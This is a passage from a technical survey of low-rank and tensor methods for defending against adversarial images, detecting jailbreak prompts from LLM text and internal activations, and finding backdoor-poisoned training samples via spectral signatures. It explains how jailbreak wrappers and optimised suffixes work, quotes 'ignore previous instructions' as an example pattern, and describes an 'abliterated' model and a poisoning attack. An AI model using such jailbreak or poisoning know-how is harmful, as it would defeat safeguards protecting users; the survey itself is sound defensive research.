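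Flattening the tensor into a matrix also gives the exact split if the two channels are placed side by side. If they are stacked vertically, all the columns of the matrix are identical, and the pursuit leaves 1.65 of each added 10 in $L$. The tensor version avoids this choice, but the user must still choose which index to put third, because the norm treats that index differently from the others. The tensor version doesn't help if the attacker adds 10 to the first row of both channels. The difference between the channels is then zero, and the whole change stays in $L$.

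The recovery theorem closely follows the one for matrices. Let $L$ have size $n\times n\times n_3$ and meet a tensor version of the incoherence condition with parameter $\mu$, and let $m$ corrupted entries lie in random positions. The program then recovers both parts exactly, with high probability, if

$$\operatorname{rank}_t(L)\le\frac{\rho_r\,n}{\mu\,(\log(n\,n_3))^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\le\rho_s\,n^2n_3$$

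where $\operatorname{rank}_t$ is the tubal rank and $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$ are unspecified positive constants. With $n_3=1$, this is the form of the matrix result. For a single colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the rank limit is $1.5\,\rho_r/\mu$, and for one of 224 by 224 pixels it is $5.3\,\rho_r/\mu$. The theorem therefore says little about individual photographs, which need many more patterns than that. Its assumption of random positions is also a poor match for a sticker, which alters neighbouring pixels and usually all three channels at once.

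The standard attack causes the same difficulty here. If it moves every entry of a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255, the change adds 9.8 to the objective when placed in $S$ and at most 9.8 when left in the low-rank part, so moving it into $S$ never lowers the objective. Lu and colleagues demonstrated the method on photographs with randomly corrupted pixels and on surveillance video, where its assumptions are more reasonable. They did not test adversarial examples.

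### A detector that merges close singular values

Ong and colleagues do flag suspect images, and they call their algorithm robust, but it has no sparse part. The algorithm rests on a theory about why classifiers fail. When two singular values of a matrix are close together, a small disturbance can greatly change the corresponding patterns. The singular values of real images fall off slowly, so many of them are close together. They suggest that classifiers depend on these unstable patterns, and that attacks make the singular values fall off even more slowly, which shows up as a rougher image.

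Their measurements agree with the direction of this claim, but the effect is small. On 1,000 ImageNet-like pictures, the average slope of the singular values was −0.072, with a standard deviation of 0.019 across images. After the fast gradient sign attack, it was −0.068. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, a detector that used the slope alone would have an area under the ROC curve of about 0.56, barely better than guessing.

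To reconstruct an image, the detector adds up its singular values from smallest to largest and sorts them into bins whose limits grow exponentially. Within each bin, it sums the singular values and averages their patterns, which leaves a few well-separated layers. A tensor train extends this procedure to colour images. The detector then measures the Euclidean distance between the image and its reconstruction, and flags the image if the distance exceeds 1,000.

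If a bin contains two layers of strength 5 and 4.9, the merged layer has strength 9.9 and the average of their patterns. Its distance from the original pair is 7.0, which is also the combined size of the pair. The score therefore depends on how much of the image lies in closely spaced layers. An attack adds to these layers, but so do foliage, gravel and other fine textures.

The reported detection rates are 99.7% for the fast gradient attack with a cap on the largest change, 94.4% for the attack of Carlini and Wagner, and 99.1% for an adversarial patch. But the test used only the 337 of 1,000 images whose clean versions scored below 1,000, which rules out false positives in the test. If the other 663 were excluded only because their clean versions scored too high, the same threshold would flag 66% of clean images. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best on pictures of single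 objects and suggest smoothing or cropping cluttered scenes first.

The attacks were also strong. The perturbations had norms of 4% to 7% of the image's norm, and the group deliberately enlarged some of them after they had fooled the classifier. The attacker knew the classifier but didn't take the detector into account. The experiment is therefore evidence that the score reacts to large perturbations of fairly simple images when the attacker ignores the detector, but it doesn't establish that the score would work as an alarm in practice.

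### Purifying images with a low-rank tensor

The simplest purifier replaces each image with its low-rank approximation and passes the result to an unchanged classifier. Cho, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *Applying Tensor Decomposition for the Robustness against Adversarial Attack*, did this with the CP and Tucker formats. They kept all three colour channels in the Tucker version and added an autoencoder after the decomposition to restore some detail. They attacked the classifier and then purified the resulting images, so their attacker was oblivious to the defence. They report that the full method's accuracy on attacked images was less than 1% below normal on MNIST and less than 10% below normal on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

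Entezari's TensorShield uses tensor trains because they are faster. She tested it on ImageNet with three attacks that could change each entry by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255. Projected gradient descent, the strongest of them in common use, takes many small steps that raise the classifier's error and, after each step, brings the change back within the limit. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent. The last row is for an older defence based on JPEG compression.

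| Defence | Projected gradient descent | Fast gradient sign | Iterative fast gradient sign | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.10 | 18.40 | 7.49 | – |
| Tensor train, batches of 5 | 51.53 | 43.59 | 50.46 | 675 |
| Tensor train, single images | 49.75 | 42.32 | 48.52 | 530 |
| Tucker, batches of 30 | 49.37 | 40.07 | 48.79 | 1,050 |
| CP, single images | 48.11 | 41.38 | 49.75 | 5,500 |
| JPEG-based defence | 44.60 | 29.40 | 38.60 | 410 |

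All the tensor formats recover much of the lost accuracy, and the differences between them are small. The best configuration is a tensor train with ranks 5, 90 and 3. Since the batch has five images and three colour channels, only the middle rank discards any information. For images of 300 by 300 pixels, the result is the same as an ordinary rank-90 approximation of a 1,500 by 900 matrix, with the images stacked vertically and the colour channels side by side. The tensor train stores this approximation in 216,034 numbers instead of 1,350,000. The main benefit therefore seems to come from a low rank and a sensible arrangement of the pixels.

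Entezari attributes the advantage of batches to structure that the perturbations share, which the decomposition can extract from several images at once. This explanation is doubtful, because a low-rank approximation keeps what the images share. If the perturbations had much in common, the purifier would preserve them. More likely, the images share some of their ordinary content, so a batch needs fewer patterns per image for the same quality.

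The attacks in these tests were not designed to get around the purifier. The paper also doesn't report accuracy on clean images, so readers can't tell whether the purifier causes the classifier to mislabel many images it would otherwise get right. Entezari proposes choosing the rank at random to make an attacker's work harder. With three possible ranks, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 50.48%, only about one point below the fixed rank, but the experiment doesn't show that randomness hinders an attacker who expects it.

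Bhattarai, Kaymak and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Defense by Tensor Factorization*, apply decompositions to both the image and the classifier. Their program cuts an image into overlapping patches and arranges them in an array with five indices: two for the patch's position, one for colour and two for the pixels within the patch. It computes a Tucker or tensor-train approximation of the array, then puts the patches back and averages the overlapping pixels. This arrangement lets the decomposition use repeated textures, since similar patches from different parts of the image can share a pattern.

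Bhattarai and colleagues also factorise the classifier's weights. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters over an image, stores its weights in a four-index array. A layer with 3 by 3 filters, 256 input channels and 256 output channels has 589,824 weights. A Tucker factorisation with 64 patterns for the inputs and 64 for the outputs replaces it with three smaller layers that have 69,632 weights in total. They expect this to make the model faster and to discard some of the minor features that attacks exploit. However, their results tables vary only the treatment of the image, so the effect of factorising the weights on robustness remains unknown.

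On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, Bhattarai and colleagues report a best balance of 85.59% accuracy on clean images and 70.24% on images altered by AutoAttack. The leading entry in the RobustBench ranking at the time had 93.25% and 70.69%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they report 42.68% accuracy under attack, compared with 42.67% for the leading entry.

These comparisons favour the tensor method. AutoAttack generated its images by attacking the classifier alone, and the purifier then cleaned them, whereas the models in the ranking faced an attack on the complete system. Bhattarai and colleagues also tuned the defence to AutoAttack by testing many combinations of patch sizes and ranks on AutoAttack images, although not on the images used in the final test.

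### How the rank trades clean accuracy against removal

As with matrix purifiers, too low a rank damages the image and too high a rank preserves the attack. An inequality from Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, separates the two effects. Let $x$ be the clean image, $e$ the attacker's change and $P$ the purifier. Then

$$\|x-P(x+e)\|\le\|x-P(x)\|+\|P(e)\|$$

The first term on the right is the detail that purification removes from the clean image, and it falls as the rank rises. The second is the part of the attack that survives, and it generally grows with the rank. The inequality assumes that $P$ is linear, which is true if the patterns are fixed in advance. But if a Tucker decomposition computes its patterns from the attacked image, they can change with the attack.

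Suppose the patterns are fixed and the core keeps 12 patterns for the height, 12 for the width and all three colours of a 32 by 32 image. A random change then retains about 12/32, or 37.5%, of its length. With 24 patterns in each direction, it retains 75%. An attacker's change isn't random, and more of it will survive if it resembles the content of ordinary images.

Cho and colleagues purified 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images at different ranks. As expected, accuracy rose until the middle of the range and then gradually fell. They chose a Tucker core about 40% of the original size and a CP rank of 8.

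Low-rank compression reduces accuracy even on clean images. Ong and colleagues compressed clean images and classified the reconstructions without retraining the model. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.3% with a Tucker decomposition at a third of the original storage, to 65.5% with a tensor train at half, and to 53.5% with CP at 46%. Some of this loss may come from rounding the stored numbers to 8 bits.

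However, the tradeoff between the two kinds of accuracy is not smooth. The next table shows three settings from Bhattarai and colleagues that differ only in the number of patterns shared across the patches. All three use the same classifier, Tucker format and 8-by-8-pixel patches.

| Patterns across patches | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.24% | 60.60% |
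| 28 | 81.22% | 57.82% |
| 36 | 87.75% | 61.95% |

In this range, a higher rank raised accuracy on clean images by ten points without lowering accuracy under attack. Other settings showed a clear trade-off between the two. With a larger classifier, one setting reached 90.75% on clean images and 61.64% under attack, and another, with larger patches, reached 83.93% and 71.60%. The published tables list only the settings that did best on the test images, so they don't show the full trade-off and probably overstate somewhat how well the method would do on new data.

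No single rank can suit all attackers. A defender who expects small perturbations can use a high rank, but an attacker with a larger budget would get more of the perturbation past it. The best rank in a test also depends on how the attacker produced the images. An attacker who knows the rank can look for a perturbation that survives the approximation, in which case the best rank could change, or no rank could stand out as best.

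### Tucker decomposition before a diffusion model

LoRID (Zollicoffer and colleagues) combines a Tucker decomposition with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise in many small steps. A diffusion purifier adds noise to the image to mask the attacker's change, then uses the network to remove both. Too much noise also destroys the object in the image, so LoRID adds a little noise, removes it, and repeats this many times.

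The Tucker step comes before the loops. According to the inequality above, it should help when the detail it removes, together with the surviving part of the attack, is smaller than the original attack. This is more likely for large perturbations. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack images made for the classifier alone:

| Largest alteration | Accuracy without Tucker | Accuracy with Tucker |
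|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 88.39% | 88.12% |
| 16/255 | 85.86% | 86.23% |
| 32/255 | 69.87% | 78.04% |

At the usual perturbation budget, the Tucker decomposition makes no useful difference. At four times that budget (32/255), accuracy is eight points higher with it. The comparison is slightly confounded because the runs with Tucker also use different numbers of diffusion steps and loops. At 32/255, for example, the method ran 12 loops without Tucker and 9 with it.

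The paper also tests an attacker who knows the purifier and computes gradients through it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.14% under this attack and 84.20% on clean images. (A summary table at the start gives 54.14%, but the improvement claimed in the text matches the higher figure.) None of these tests includes the Tucker step, which the paper omits where it would take too long to compute. The results therefore measure only the diffusion loops, not whether the low-rank step adds any protection against an adaptive attacker.

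### Fitting the image without fitting the attack

Ordinary tensor methods are designed to reproduce the input image, so if that image is adversarial, a perfect reconstruction also reproduces the attack. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) change the objective to prevent this in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*. Their method, Tensor Network Purification, uses no trained purifier and fits a new tensor train to each image.

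It first enlarges the image to 256 by 256 pixels and rearranges each colour channel into an array with eight indices of four values each. The first index selects a quarter of the picture, the second a quarter of that quarter, and so on down to a single pixel. This format is called a quantised tensor train, and if no rank exceeds 16, it describes the 65,536 pixels of a channel with 4,640 numbers. Unlike the formats above, it takes account of which pixels are close together.

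The fit proceeds from coarse to fine. The program averages blocks of 2 by 2 pixels to get a 128 by 128 image and fits a tensor train to it in the usual way. It then enlarges the result and starts the full-resolution fit from it. The averaging is meant to make the attacker's change smaller and more like Gaussian noise, which squared error handles well. For 512 ImageNet pictures, the distribution of the changes came closer to a Gaussian with each round of averaging. The argument is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where each original pixel covers an 8 by 8 block of the enlarged input, so the averaging mostly mixes copies of the same pixel.

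At full resolution, a standard fit would restore the attack. The new method instead looks for an image $y$ that minimises

$$\|x-(y+\delta)\|_2+\|p-y\|_2$$

where $x$ is the received image and $p$ is the enlarged coarse reconstruction. The auxiliary change $\delta$ may alter each pixel by at most 0.1. Before each update of $y$, the program chooses $\delta$ by taking a step that increases a loss based on structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. The first term asks $y$ to match the received image only after this shift, so copying $x$ exactly is no longer the best answer. The second term pulls $y$ towards the coarse version, from which the averaging should already have removed part of the attack.

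Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 in the clean image, 0.53 after the attack and 0.50 in the coarse version. An ordinary fit pulls the pixel toward 0.53. If $\delta$ is zero and the distances are squared, the new objective is lowest at 0.515, which removes half of the change. With the unsquared distances in the published formula, every value from 0.50 to 0.53 is equally good for this pixel on its own, so the result depends heavily on the starting point and the choice of $\delta$. The method does not guarantee that $y$ approaches the clean image. $\delta$ is also not a sparse part, since it may change every pixel by a small amount.

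The effect appears in a comparison on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack changes of up to 8/255. A tensor ring is a tensor train whose two ends are joined.

| Purifier | Error on clean images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.73% | 0.00% |
| Tensor ring | 0.017 | 94.34% | 0.98% |
| Tensor train | 0.051 | 87.30% | 36.13% |
| Quantised tensor train | 0.061 | 84.57% | 51.56% |
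| Coarse-to-fine fit, ordinary objective | 0.063 | 80.86% | 44.14% |
| Tensor Network Purification | 0.064 | 82.23% | 55.27% |

The tensor ring reproduced the images almost perfectly but gave almost no protection. The methods that lost more detail did better under attack. Loss of detail explains only part of the difference, because the last two rows have nearly the same error on clean images, and the new objective still gains 11 points under attack.

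Clean accuracy falls by 12.5 points, so a detector based on label changes would have a false positive rate of at least 12.5%.

The results depend heavily on the classifier. With a classifier trained on adversarial examples and 20 million synthetic images, accuracy was 91.99% on clean images and 72.85% under attack, compared with 92.16% and 67.73% for the same classifier without purification. The method reached 62.30% and 44.34% on CIFAR-100, and 65.43% and 42.77% on ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255. Lin and colleagues describe these results as state of the art, but they tested only 512 images per setting. That gives a margin of error of about four points, which is larger than their 1.84-point lead over the next-best method on ImageNet. Purification is also slow, taking 12.4 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 14.1 for an ImageNet image, compared with 1.5 and 5.1 seconds for a diffusion purifier.

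The paper names AutoAttack and a version of projected gradient descent that averages gradients over repeated runs, but it does not state whether the gradients passed through the purifier, which is the most important detail of the test. The running time suggests that they did not. The second attack used 200 steps with 20 runs each, so including the purifier in every run would have required 4,000 purifications per image. At the reported speed, that would have taken nearly 14 hours for one image and 294 days for 512 images on one graphics card. Processing many images together would shorten this, but probably not enough to make the test practical on the hardware described. The figures are therefore best read as results against an oblivious attacker.

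The paper argues that the method is difficult to attack because it has no fixed parameters and builds a new representation for each input. An attacker who knows the algorithm can still run it on his own images and observe which changes survive, although this takes a lot of computation without trained weights.

Results for DiffPure, an earlier diffusion purifier, show how much the choice of attack matters. Both recent papers test it on CIFAR-10 with the same type of classifier, the same clean accuracy (89.02%) and the same perturbation limit (8/255). Its accuracy under attack is 70.64% in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, but 46.88% in that by Zollicoffer and colleagues, whose attacker knew about the purifier. The 24-point gap is about as large as the biggest leads the two papers claim over other defences.

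## Tensor factors as signals of jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt rewords or surrounds a harmful request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) divides a typical jailbreak into a template, such as a scenario that seems to justify answering, and a payload, which is the harmful request. Attackers can reuse one template with many payloads. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) calls such attacks wrappers and distinguishes them from attacks that rewrite the whole request, often using a language model.

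The tensor methods for detecting jailbreak prompts use only the low-rank part of the decomposition. They represent each prompt by how strongly a few shared patterns appear in it, then pass these numbers to a classifier trained on labelled jailbreaks.

### Why text has no altered pixels

An altered image has the same pixel grid as the original, so one can subtract the two and count the changed entries. Text has no fixed grid, so adding a word at the start of a prompt shifts every later word. There is also no natural way to measure the size of a change such as replacing "cat" with "dog", and a jailbreak written from scratch has no clean original to compare it with.

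A wrapper contains the original request, but most of its text is template. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreaks collected in the wild, reports that the average jailbreak prompt has 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), 1.5 times as many as an ordinary prompt. If the request takes up 20 of them, the template makes up 96% of the prompt. Popular templates also recur, so they could become part of the regular pattern in a large stack of prompts, like the white square that an attacker pasted into over a hundred images.

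The closest equivalent of a sticker is an optimised suffix, a string of tokens that a search program appends to the request. In most language models, the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the earlier ones, so a suffix leaves the earlier states unchanged. In a table of these states with one row per token, it would alter only the last rows, which the sparse part of a decomposition could in principle represent.

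### Word pairs within a prompt

*CoCoTen* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2025) analyses the text of prompts without running a language model. For each prompt, it counts how often each pair of words occurs within a short window, typically five words long, which gives a square table with a row and a column for every word in the collection's vocabulary. It then stacks the tables and approximates the stack in the CP format with ten layers. Layer $r$ consists of two lists of word weights, $a_r$ and $b_r$, and a list $c_r$ with one value for each prompt. For example, a layer might give large weights to "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" in both word lists, and $c_r(k)$ would then show how strongly prompt $k$ uses that combination. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each prompt's ten values replace a table of 100 million entries, nearly all zero. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labels each prompt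 according to the labelled prompts with the most similar values.

The baselines were a random forest and a support vector machine, both using weighted word counts, and BERT, a pretrained language model. The table gives F1 scores for different shares of labelled prompts.

| Collection | Prompts | CoCoTen, 0.5% labelled | Random forest, 0.5% | CoCoTen, 20% labelled | Random forest, 20% | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
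| Jailbreak Classification | 1,306 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Jailbreak LLMs | 2,736 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Mixture of the two | 2,691 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| WildJailbreak | 4,000 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

With 0.5% of the labels, or only about 7 to 20 prompts, CoCoTen does much better than the random forest, but the random forest has learned almost nothing at that point. For comparison, a classifier that gives every prompt the same label has an F1 score of 0.33 on balanced data, averaged over the two classes. With 1% of the labels, CoCoTen's lead shrinks to 3 to 9 points on three of the four collections, and with 20% the random forest is ahead on all four.

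CoCoTen took 18 to 48 seconds per collection for all the label shares together, compared with 58 to 112 seconds for the random forest, 98 to 2,826 for the support vector machine, and 975 to 1,598 for a single pass of BERT.

Some of CoCoTen's advantage with few labels probably comes from how it was tested. It decomposes all the prompts together, including those it later classifies, so it can learn from their wording without their labels. A chat service, by contrast, has to classify each prompt as it arrives.

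### Prompts inside the model

Kadali and Papalexakis then moved from words to the model's internal states in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025). They run each prompt through a model and record one layer's output as a table with a row for each token position and a column for each hidden dimension. They stack the tables, compute a CP decomposition of the stack, and again use each prompt's factor values as features.

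GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, was tested on 240 labelled prompts from the Jailbreak Classification collection. Mamba-2, which replaces attention with a recurrent mechanism, was tested on 400 from the same collection. In five-fold cross-validation, the classifiers' best F1 score was 94.5% for GPT-J, from the attention output of layer 26, and 94.2% for Mamba-2, from the corresponding component of layer 32. Each score is the highest of 48 combinations of layer, component and classifier, so it probably overstates performance on new prompts. The paper includes no outside baseline or running times.

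In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) extend the analysis to eight models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with 20 layers in each CP decomposition. They plot F1 by layer and describe the scores as consistently high, but again don't compare them with another detector's. They claim minimal overhead but don't report running times or the number of prompts used to train the classifiers.

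The 2026 paper also uses the factors to block jailbreaks. The experiment used an "abliterated" Llama model, one whose safety training had been removed. Whenever the classifier gave a layer a jailbreak probability above 0.7, the program skipped that layer's output. With this method, 78 of 100 jailbreaks failed to produce a harmful answer, and 6 of 100 harmless prompts produced disrupted output. Skipping only attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks and disrupted the output of 8 harmless prompts.

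The paper counts incoherent text as a successful defence against a jailbreak and doesn't report how many of the 100 jailbreak prompts would have failed without any intervention. The figure of 78 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of skipping layers. With only 100 harmless prompts, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

### Scoring a new prompt

Once the patterns are fixed, a new prompt needs its own factor values. The natural choice for CoCoTen would be to keep the word lists $a_r$ and $b_r$ and fit only the new values to the prompt's table $X_{\text{new}}$:

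$$\min_c\ \Big\|X_{\text{new}}-\sum_{r=1}^{R}c_r\,a_rb_r^T\Big\|_F^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with $R$ unknowns, so solving it takes little time. However, the CoCoTen paper gives no such rule, and any word outside the original vocabulary would have no entry in the table.

The 2026 method does have a rule. It takes a feature vector $x$ from a layer, projects it onto the factors in the columns of $W$, and converts the result to a probability:

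$$z=W^Tx,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^Tz+b)}}$$

Suppose two unit-length factors have an inner product of 0.5, and the classifier has weights $w=(2,-1)$ and offset $b=-0.5$. An input equal to the first factor has projections $z=(1,\,0.5)$, which give $p=0.73$, just above the threshold. Least squares would give $z=(1,0)$ instead. The two methods can differ because CP factors need not be at right angles, but the difference does no harm if the classifier was trained on projections computed in the same way. The paper doesn't explain how it reduces a prompt's many token positions to the single vector $x$.

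An input orthogonal to both factors has a projection of zero and a probability of 0.38, however far it lies from the training data. A detector based on the sparse part or on distance from the normal patterns would respond to such an input, but this one discards everything outside its patterns. Like robust PCA, the method assumes that a few patterns describe most of the data. However, it has no explicit sparse part, no theorem establishes when the factors separate jailbreaks from other prompts, and it needs labels to determine which factor values are suspicious.

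### Topic, length or template

A high classification score shows that two sets of prompts differ, but the difference may be their length rather than an attempt to evade restrictions. A five-word window moved along a prompt of 370 words produces 1,470 word pairs, compared with 2,210 for a prompt of 555 words. CoCoTen's factor values therefore grow with prompt length unless the program corrects for it. Length can also affect stacks of internal states, because all the tables need the same number of rows and the program has to pad short prompts or cut long ones.

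One result for GPT-J would fit this explanation. A linear support vector machine scored exactly 77.1% on the attention outputs of each of the six layers tested. This suggests that it used a property of the prompts that hardly changes from layer to layer, possibly length. None of the three papers reports how well a classifier would do using only length.

The choice of harmless prompts also matters. Two of the CoCoTen collections contain 1,405 jailbreaks from the same repository, but only the first takes its harmless prompts from there too. With 20% of the labels, CoCoTen scores 0.69 on the first collection and 0.89 on the second. *Do Anything Now* found that most jailbreaks in the repository resemble ordinary role-play prompts, which may explain the lower score. Kadali and Papalexakis instead attribute it to duplicates and poor text quality in the first collection.

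There is some support for their explanation. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained BERT mainly on prompts from the same repository and reached 98.4% accuracy, so the prompts can't be inherently hard to separate. But their results also show that wording alone reveals a lot, since a tree-based classifier that used only weighted word counts, and no language model's internal states, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.986.

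In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether classifiers on internal states learn such surface features. They used the full hidden state of the last token rather than tensor factors, and plain harmful requests rather than elaborate jailbreaks. One classifier, trained on Llama 3.1 8B states, had 99.4% accuracy on prompts from its training collections but recognised only 7.5% of the harmful requests in another collection, HarmBench.

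Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of test prompts with innocent content, for example changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The Llama classifiers correctly accepted only about 21% of the altered HarmBench prompts, but they accepted 98% after GPT-4o paraphrased the same requests. The classifiers had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful collections. Tensor factors summarize similar internal states, and compression alone gives no reason to expect them to keep the harmful intent and drop the phrasing.

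Templates can also make a test too easy. If the training and test prompts share templates, a nearest-neighbour classifier can succeed by matching the template, even when the payloads differ. *ConceptGuard* (2025) found internal features that responded to a fixed opening phrase shared by every prompt in its dataset. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) avoids a similar problem by keeping all answers to one question on the same side of the train-test split. A jailbreak test could likewise keep all prompts built on one template on the same side.

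Their method, which looks for factual errors rather than jailbreaks, also avoids padding. It summarises each hidden dimension by its maximum and its 5% and 95% quantiles over the tokens, then projects the summaries onto learned Tucker patterns. Only the final classifier needs labelled answers.

None of the tensor papers tests detection on a type of jailbreak left out of training. Hawkins and colleagues did this with BERT, which detected between 92% and 100% of the prompts of each omitted type. The rate was lowest for appeals to ethics, the type least like the others. However, another classifier assigned the type labels for most prompts, and three of the five types were variants of one strategy.

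The 200 test prompts in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* came from the same repository as the training jailbreaks. Kadali and Papalexakis state that their data contain no optimised suffixes and no prompts from automated attacks such as PAIR. None of the three papers reports a test with prompts written to evade its detectors. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got past the layer-skipping defence used personas or role-play, which were already common in the training data.

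### Sparse features in activations

The low-rank plus sparse split has mostly been used to compress language models. *Compression Trinity* (2026) reviews methods that apply it to a model's weights. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) comes closer to detection. It splits numerical representations of captions from several models into a low-rank consensus and a residual, and uses the residual to find hallucinations. The low-rank part keeps only the largest singular values, and nothing forces the residual to be sparse.

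*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) uses sparsity to flag unsafe prompts, and its basic detector needs no unsafe examples. A sparse autoencoder converts each internal state into a longer list of features, most of them zero. In some of the models, about 100 of 16,384 features are active at a time. The simpler of the paper's two methods groups safe prompts into clusters and keeps only the features most often active on safe prompts. It scores a new prompt by summing the absolute differences between the prompt's kept features and the average of the nearest cluster.

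Suppose two kept features average 3 and 2 in a cluster. A new prompt with values of 0 and 2 for those features gets a score of 3. If the prompt also activates a feature that safe prompts almost never activate, the score stays at 3 because the method dropped that feature. Robust PCA would probably put such a rare feature in $S$, so the method measures something quite different from the size of a sparse part.

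On Llama 3 8B, this detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.937, compared with 0.972 for a classifier trained on unsafe examples and 0.913 for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average relative to the usual spread. On the smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, the detector's area was only 0.762. The detector learns from safe prompts alone, so every unsafe category in the test is new to it, which makes this a harder test than those of the tensor methods. Chen and colleagues also report the share of unsafe prompts caught at a false positive rate of 5%, but that rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms per million safe prompts.

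Activations may still have a structure that resembles $L+S$. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds that some autoencoder features are active on a large share of tokens and track properties such as word position and part of speech. When the researchers removed the subspace spanned by these features and retrained the autoencoder, almost no such features reappeared. One could treat that subspace as the low-rank part and the remaining features as the sparse part. But the sparse features would then describe the ordinary content of every prompt, so a large $S$ would not by itself indicate a jailbreak.

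## Finding poisoned training samples and malicious model updates

A defender who controls training can examine the whole dataset before anyone uses the model. Each column of the table is one training sample or, in federated learning, one participant's update. Poisoning alters only some columns, so it is natural to model it as column-sparse corruption. However, poisoned samples tend to resemble each other, and the best-known detectors look for a strong pattern they share instead of computing a sparse part.

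### From pixels to learned features

Suppose an attacker adds 500 photographs of planes to the 5,000 bird images in CIFAR-10, recolours one pixel in each and labels them "bird". Recolouring one pixel moves an image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.73. Ordinary differences between photographs are much larger. If overall brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1 per entry, that variation alone has a standard deviation of 5.5 along the brightness direction.

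Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give a condition under which the strongest direction in the data separates the two groups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share, let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the means of the clean and poisoned samples, and let neither group have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

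Then some threshold along the strongest direction has less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples below it. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the condition requires the means to be at least $8.1\sigma$ apart, which is a distance of 45 if $\sigma$ is 5.5. The recoloured pixel contributes at most 1.73 to the distance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method could still work on pixels. However, when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

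Training strengthens the signal because the network has to label the marked planes as birds, and the mark is its best evidence for that label. Its later layers therefore learn to respond strongly to the mark, and their outputs, called learned features, can separate images that are hard to tell apart by their pixels. To get these features, the defender must first train a model on the suspect data, and that model learns the backdoor too.

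### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a network on the full dataset.
2. For each label, collect the features $R(x_i)$ of its samples from one of the last layers and subtract their mean $\bar R$.
3. Find the top singular direction $v$ of the centred features.
4. Score each sample by its squared projection, $\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and retrain from scratch.

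For example, suppose there are ten samples with two features each, and the second feature is the response to the mark. Eight samples are clean and lie at $(\pm1,\pm0.5)$, two at each combination of signs. The two poisoned samples lie at (0, 5). The mean is (0, 1). After centring, the squares add up to 8 along the first feature and 42 along the second, so $v$ is (0, 1). The poisoned samples score 16, and the clean ones score 0.25 or 2.25. Removing the three samples with the highest scores discards both poisoned samples and one clean one.

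The signal that identifies the poisoned samples here is in the strongest layer of the table, not in the remainder. A trigger shared by many columns is itself a regular pattern, so it ends up in this layer, just as the repeated change ended up in the low-rank part. A detector that treated this layer as the normal pattern and scored the remainder would give the poisoned samples 0 and every clean sample 1.

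Measurements on CIFAR-10 show the same effect. Tran and colleagues report that the three largest singular values for clean cat images were 1,017, 892 and 878. After they added marked car images labelled as cats, the values were 1,884, 1,031 and 914. The poison seems to have added a new direction with the largest singular value and moved the others down one place.

The next table shows some of their results. Attack success is the share of marked test images that the model assigns to the attacker's label. The last column gives this share for a model trained on clean data, which sometimes makes the same mistake by chance.

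| Target label | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In the first row, the method missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images, but the 57 that remained were too few to keep the backdoor working. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets, which increases the normal variation within the class.

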